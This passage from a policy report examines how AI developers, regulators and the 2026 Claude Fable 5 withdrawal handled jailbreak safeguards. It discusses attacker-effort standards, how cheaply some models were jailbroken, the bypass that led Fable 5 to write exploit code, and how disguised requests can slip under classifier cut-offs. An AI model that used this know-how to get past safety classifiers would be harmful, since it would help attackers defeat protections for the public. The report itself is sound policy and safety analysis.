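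OpenAI has described these safeguards at length, including which tests it ran and how Astra performed, and it has good reason to keep some details secret from attackers. But it has not said which test result would have made it wait longer before release. A published minimum, such as a number of expert hours, would let outsiders check whether OpenAI had changed its standard to fit the model.

### Refusal limits at Meta and xAI

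The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, contains one of the few numerical minimums for safeguards. The example, which Meta calls illustrative, uses BioTIER, SecureBio's test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests. A model whose abilities put it above "moderate" risk must refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a "typical adversarial attack portfolio". Meta says it may raise these minimums where the risk is greater.

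The 40% limit is hard to interpret because it doesn't specify an attacker budget. Suppose it applies to each attack separately, and an attacker can try several on the same request. If the attacks fail independently, two would both fail on 0.4² = 16% of requests, and five would all fail on about 1%. Meta may instead mean that 40% of requests must withstand every attack in the portfolio, in which case the result depends on the portfolio's size. Under either reading, a model could meet the limit while attackers got harmful answers to 60% of requests.

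SecureBio's tests give some idea of how strict the 80% limit is. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the BioTIER requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, while OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2%. If Meta counted refusals in the same way, Astra would narrowly pass and GPT-5.6 Sol would fail. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's jailbreaks. A model can answer many borderline requests and still be hard to jailbreak, so its refusal rate is a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes.

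Meta specifies attempts more precisely when it tests for dangerous abilities, giving a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta concludes that it poses at most a moderate risk of the cyberattacks in question. If attempts are independent, a model with a 13% chance of solving each challenge per attempt would be expected to solve about 75% of them within ten attempts. Meta could set its refusal limit the same way, by capping the share of harmful requests that an attacker can get answered within ten attempts, or a thousand.

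Meta also distinguishes small groups of attackers with low or moderate skill, who might get help with known weapons, from skilled groups with extensive resources, who might develop new ones. For a model accessible only through Meta's products or an interface, it assumes attackers have the best available jailbreaks. For a downloadable model, it assumes they can also train the model further.

Under the first version, reaching the High threshold meant "Do not release" and reaching Critical meant "Stop". The 2026 version lets Meta release a High or Critical model, or keep developing a Critical one, if it shows that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The strength of those safeguards therefore matters more now.

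xAI, the developer of Grok and now part of SpaceXAI, set a limit that looks much stricter. Under its risk management framework of August 2025, it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This limit also lacked an attacker budget, so it didn't cover people who keep asking.

FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 show that a model may meet such a limit and still be cheap to jailbreak. Without a jailbreak, the model answered 4% of the harmful questions, less than 1 in 20, but finding a universal jailbreak cost an estimated $206 or less in four of the five domains. FAR.AI's questions differ from xAI's, so these results don't show whether Grok 4.5 met xAI's limit.

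### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google DeepMind relies on safety cases instead of a refusal limit. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. One of them covers models that help attackers with low to medium resources cause mass harm with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches such a level can go on general release only after an internal governance body judges its safety case adequate.

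A safety case can include an effort curve and an estimate of how many people would persist, as in the example by Clymer and colleagues. But the framework doesn't require either, and it doesn't specify a budget for "low to medium resources". Two safety cases could therefore assume very different attackers and both satisfy the framework.

### RAND's attacker tiers

Developers are clearer about effort when they discuss the theft of model weights. A thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards, just as anyone can with a model whose developer published them. In a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND sorted potential thieves into five tiers by their people, time and money:

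| Tier | Type of operation | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional, opportunistic efforts | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people for several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions, such as state agencies | A hundred people for a year | Up to $10 million |
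| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A thousand people for years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop most attacks from the attacker tier with the same number. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers have security roughly equal to SL4. The team in its example has "millions of dollars", which is between the budgets of the third and fourth tiers. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended SL2 for models that could help with biological or cyber attacks, and higher levels for models that could automate AI research.

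In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the scope of its protections against theft, which no longer cover sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger at that level of ability came from many people using a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. The effort needed for a jailbreak may therefore matter more than the effort needed to steal the weights, even though the policies describe the effort for a jailbreak less precisely.

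RAND's scale would be fairly easy to adapt to jailbreaks. The universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, fall within the first tier's budget. A developer could promise that a second-tier attacker, with several weeks and $10,000, would probably fail to find a universal jailbreak, and a red team could test this directly.

The higher tiers would be much harder to test, because imitating an attacker at the fourth would mean employing a hundred people for a year. The scale also doesn't cover some ways a jailbreak differs from a theft. Many people can attempt or share a jailbreak, and the developer can patch it. A promise based on RAND's tiers would therefore also need to specify the number of attackers and how quickly the developer would patch a jailbreak.

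### Who decides whether the safeguards are enough?

At each of these companies, insiders make the final decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy, approve its risk reports and decide on releases. OpenAI's leadership decided on Astra's safeguards after a recommendation from its internal safety group. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides.

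Anthropic gives outsiders a limited role. It must get an external review if a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The trustees can request a review in other cases. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they see a nearly complete version of the report. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, but they can't block a release. In a separate review roughly once a year, outsiders check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

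Meta promises to publish the attacks it used to test a model's safeguards and to justify why it chose them. This could help outsiders judge whether its "typical" portfolio of attacks resembles what real attackers use. They would learn even more if Meta also reported the number of attempts at each attack.

Executives who judge safeguards also have a commercial reason to approve a release, and vague standards make approval easier. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. It suggests that auditors or standards organisations could review the arguments in the meantime.

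### How the policies scored

Stelling and colleagues compared 12 companies' policies with practice in other industries, scoring each policy against 65 criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for doing so. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

Every company could improve its policy by copying its competitors, but a policy that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. The most common gaps included the lack of numerical limits on risk and of ability levels at which a company would pause development. Few companies searched systematically for risks that nobody had yet thought of.

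The scores measure what companies had written by 2025, which may differ from what they do. Some policies have since changed. For example, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, and Meta has added a refusal limit. But without a stated limit on risk, it is still hard to work out how much effort the safeguards should require of an attacker.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show they comply. Companies that sign it choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. They usually have to define measurable tiers based on a model's abilities, and add a safety margin for errors in their assessments and weaknesses in their safeguards. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

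The Code requires safeguards to be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, and requires companies to specify which attackers their security measures should stop. It doesn't specify how many attempts, hours or dollars the safeguards should withstand. A company could meet these requirements with a rule based on attackers who spend one day or on attackers who spend a hundred days, if it could justify the choice.

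Regulators can challenge that choice. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, The Next Web reports. It can also fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to develop a common standard for attacker effort, for example by rejecting a safety assessment that assumed only casual attackers.

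### State laws in the US

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law specifies how large the harm must be, but developers choose the thresholds, the safeguards and which attackers to plan for.

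OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with the Californian law and the EU Code. OpenAI still bases its decisions on its Preparedness Framework, so the new document didn't replace the "sufficiently minimized" standard with a legal one.

Laws of this type can make a company's own promises enforceable, which gives companies a reason not to publish a specific figure unless regulators require one from everyone. If a developer promises that its safeguards will withstand 100 hours of expert work and a red team breaks them in 60, the developer may have broken the law. A competitor that promised only that breaking its safeguards would take "considerable time and effort" would be much harder to hold to account.

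New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Like California's law, the act lets developers decide how much effort an attacker should need to get past their safeguards.

The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state. An auditor could check whether a company had tested its safeguards as promised and whether the results supported its claims. But if the company's framework contains no figure for attacker effort, the auditor will have nothing precise to compare the results with.

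## What happened when a bypass led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a bypass that Anthropic considered minor, and the public lost access for almost three weeks. Company policies and laws don't state how much effort a bypass should take or what should happen when somebody finds one, so the government and Anthropic had to settle both questions after the model was already in use.

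### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. In the month before, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

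However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. The two accounts are compatible if this jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal.

Researchers at Amazon then got past the cyber safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is also said to have discussed the matter with US officials, as part of a broader concern about what the most capable models can do.

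On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone. CNAS says this was the first time the government had used such powers to restrict an AI model.

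On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### What each side argued

The government said little in public about its reasons. Anthropic says the directive gave no details of the security concern and officials described the evidence only verbally. According to CNAS, the administration called the bypass a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", and acted after Anthropic didn't immediately fix it and take the model offline. CNAS also mentions reports from several other companies, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one report.

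The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* gives a fuller argument for government intervention. Anthropic had decided that the version without strict safeguards was too dangerous for the public. If people could easily bypass the safeguards, Fable 5 might be similarly dangerous, and governments intervene when other technologies create foreseeable risks of that size.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only simple, previously known flaws. When it later tested other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that these results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because someone could have used it on other software and found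 flaws that the smaller models would miss. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest model, but its account describes no tests on harder targets.

The company also argued that if everyone had to withdraw a model over one narrow bypass, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a mathematical proof from the same month, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof supports the premise that some bypass always exists, but it doesn't establish how much effort the remaining bypasses take.

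Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. ITPro notes that the Pentagon had recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that officials had clashed with the company over AI regulation and domestic surveillance. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the eventual settlement a "fragile truce".

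### The safety margin

Part of the disagreement came from how Anthropic sets its classifiers. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
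| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The blocked requests in the last two categories make up the safety margin, which Anthropic made much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A simplified classifier shows the trade-off between missing harmful requests and blocking harmless ones. Suppose it gives each request a danger score. Harmful requests score 80 on average and harmless ones 20, and both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15. One request in a thousand is harmful. For every million requests, moving the cut-off from 60 down to 40 has this effect:

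| Requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Those scoring above 60 | 91 | 3,800 |
| Those scoring above 40 | 4 | 91,000 |

The wider margin stops 87 more harmful requests and blocks about 87,000 more harmless ones, or a thousand for each harmful request stopped.

The margin also helps against jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker can disguise any request to lower its score by 25 points. With a cut-off of 60, a typical harmful request drops from 80 to 55 and gets through. With a cut-off of 40, the classifier still blocks it, and the disguise works only on requests that originally scored below 65. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only behaviour inside the margin. It treats jailbreaks that unlock harmful behaviour, whether narrow or universal, as more serious.

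Anthropic classed Amazon's bypass as minor, but its own categories only partly support that judgement. It counts finding flaws that weaker models can also find as low-risk, but it lists writing exploits as high-risk, and Fable 5 wrote one. Anthropic could answer that an exploit Haiku 4.5 could also write is hardly dangerous. Still, an official who read the list literally would have concluded that Fable 5 had done something its safeguards should have stopped.

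Blocking a wide margin of harmless behaviour makes this kind of dispute more likely, because there are more ways to bypass the safeguards and get a harmless answer. Each of these bypasses can look like a failure of the safeguards.

### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to one technique. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

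The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained about excessive blocking before the suspension. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws, so some users may still get similar help. Passing requests to Opus 4.8 makes sense if the goal is to withhold only what Fable 5 adds, but it means the new classifier probably took little away from attackers.

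The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't measure how much effort a new bypass would take. FAR.AI's search, which found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 among 1,500 combinations of known techniques, is more informative about that. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides some evidence from actual misuse. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and it concerned distillation, the training of another model on their outputs. However, the report includes only notable cases that Anthropic detected, and Fable 5 had been public for less than three months.

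### The missing rule

Neither side could point to an agreed level of breadth, cost or capability gain at which a bypass justifies withdrawing a model. Different rules would have led to different decisions about the same bypass:

| Withdraw the model if | Decision |
|---|---|
| Anyone finds any bypass | Withdraw |
| Someone finds a universal jailbreak | Keep |
| A bypass gives attackers help that weaker models can't | Keep, on Anthropic's evidence |
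| Experts need less than 100 hours to find a bypass | Unclear |

The last decision is unclear because Anthropic's account omits how long Amazon's researchers worked. If they started on release day, they had less than four days, but a team of ten could work several hundred hours in that time.

Past practice offered no clear standard either. CNAS reports that in April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. That bypass was broader than Amazon's, yet it led to no export controls. Fable 5's underlying model was more capable, which may have been a good reason to treat the two differently, but officials had published no rule for doing so. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to give the government new models 30 days before release, but Fable 5 came out only a week later.

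The size of the capability gain was probably the crux. Suppose that withdrawing a model costs its users $20 million a day, and that leaving it online risks a cyberattack that would do $1 billion of damage. Withdrawal is worth the cost if the bypass raises the daily chance of that attack by more than

$20 million / $1 billion = 2 percentage points.

If attackers can get the same help from other models, the bypass barely raises the chance and the model should stay online. If the bypass gives them abilities that no other public model has, an increase of two percentage points might be plausible. Anthropic based its argument on what the bypass had produced so far, while the Center for AI Safety based its argument on what the model could do if its safeguards failed completely. A narrow bypass found within days of release may also be a sign that attackers could find broader ones, which a comparison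 with weaker models can't rule out.

A rule would also have to specify the response and the time allowed for it. CNAS lists several responses, from patching the jailbreak to restricting access to users with a verified identity to cutting off the public. Anthropic couldn't restrict access because it had no way to verify nationality in time, so it responded to a directive about foreigners by withdrawing the model for everyone. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues has a month to bring risk back down, whereas the directive took effect immediately.

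### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for grading jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four axes:

| Axis | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences |
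| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops and assigns CJS-0.

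Graders can raise the calculated level, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safe behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

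Anthropic shows how the baseline works with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A jailbroken model that finds it today gets CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it.

Under this method, graders would probably have rated Amazon's bypass CJS-0 or close to it if they accepted Anthropic's evidence about weaker models. That result is reasonable, but it means a party to the dispute designed a scale on which its own case looks minor. Grading by capability gain also has a weakness shared by any comparison with available models, which is that the grade falls when another developer releases a more dangerous model.

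### Effort on the scale

Two of the axes measure effort directly. Discoverability is the effort of obtaining a jailbreak, and ease of weaponization is the effort of turning it into a working attack. Schechter's cost to break includes both. Capability gain is what the attacker gets for the effort, though it partly reflects the hacking skill that the model makes unnecessary. Breadth is how many uses the attacker gets from one discovery.

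The effort scores can change even if the model does not. A jailbreak that took months to find scores zero for discoverability while its finder keeps it secret, and gets the full score once somebody posts it online. This reflects how sharing reduces the effort an attack takes. The scores reflect effort less well when an attack needs many retries. A jailbreak that works once in a thousand tries would score low for ease of weaponization, although a script can make a thousand tries with little human effort.

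Adding the scores also hides which attackers benefit. Suppose one jailbreak helps experts a lot but is secret and hard to use, and scores 4 + 1 + 0 + 0 on the four axes. Another helps slightly and is fairly easy to find, and scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 2. Both total 5, but the first is worse if the main danger is a few persistent experts, and the second may be worse if the main danger is many casual attackers.

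Anthropic designed the scale to help developers decide which reported jailbreaks to deal with first and explain them to governments, so it grades only jailbreaks that somebody has already found. Each grade covers just one of the attacks that an effort curve takes into account. Two jailbreaks could both be graded CJS-1 even if testers needed 10 hours of searching to find one in model P and 10,000 hours to find the other in model Q. A model that nobody has tested has no graded jailbreaks.

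The levels also can't be added up to give a figure for the whole model. If each level were five times as serious as the one below, a CJS-3 jailbreak would be as serious as 25 separate CJS-1 jailbreaks. Graders may raise a level when several jailbreaks work together, but the draft has no formula for the combined risk and doesn't set a level at which a developer should withdraw a model. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

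### Criticism and later proposals

Resilient Cyber compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave them a common way to describe severity but turned out to be a poor guide to what to fix first, because a base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a method that accounts for such facts. Similarly, none of the CJS scale's four axes covers what the model has access to, although the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

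Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies owning the scale that others use to judge their models. It prefers an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author and Anthropic are both founding members of that project.

CNAS had proposed a different set of axes in late June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Three of them roughly match Anthropic's: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the method. The fourth is depth, which separates a jailbreak that works for one reply from one that lasts through a long agentic task. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to grade each reported jailbreak after reproducing it and trying it on other companies' models. The government would then have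 its own comparison with weaker models before deciding whether to restrict a model.

In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave supported the CJS scale and asked other developers to help extend it to biological weapons and other catastrophic risks. They also praised Anthropic's new programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme pays nothing, but researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure after the suspension, since Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks is still much more restrictive.

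The Frontier Model Forum's rating system, which Ferreira reported on in November, uses criteria close to three of Anthropic's four axes. The system could become the shared standard that was missing in June, because the Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In late November, Anthropic still described its own scale as an early draft.

The government's standard is harder to assess. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework in August for evaluating the most capable models but decided not to publish it. The public therefore can't check whether the framework defines the kind of bypass that would justify another withdrawal.
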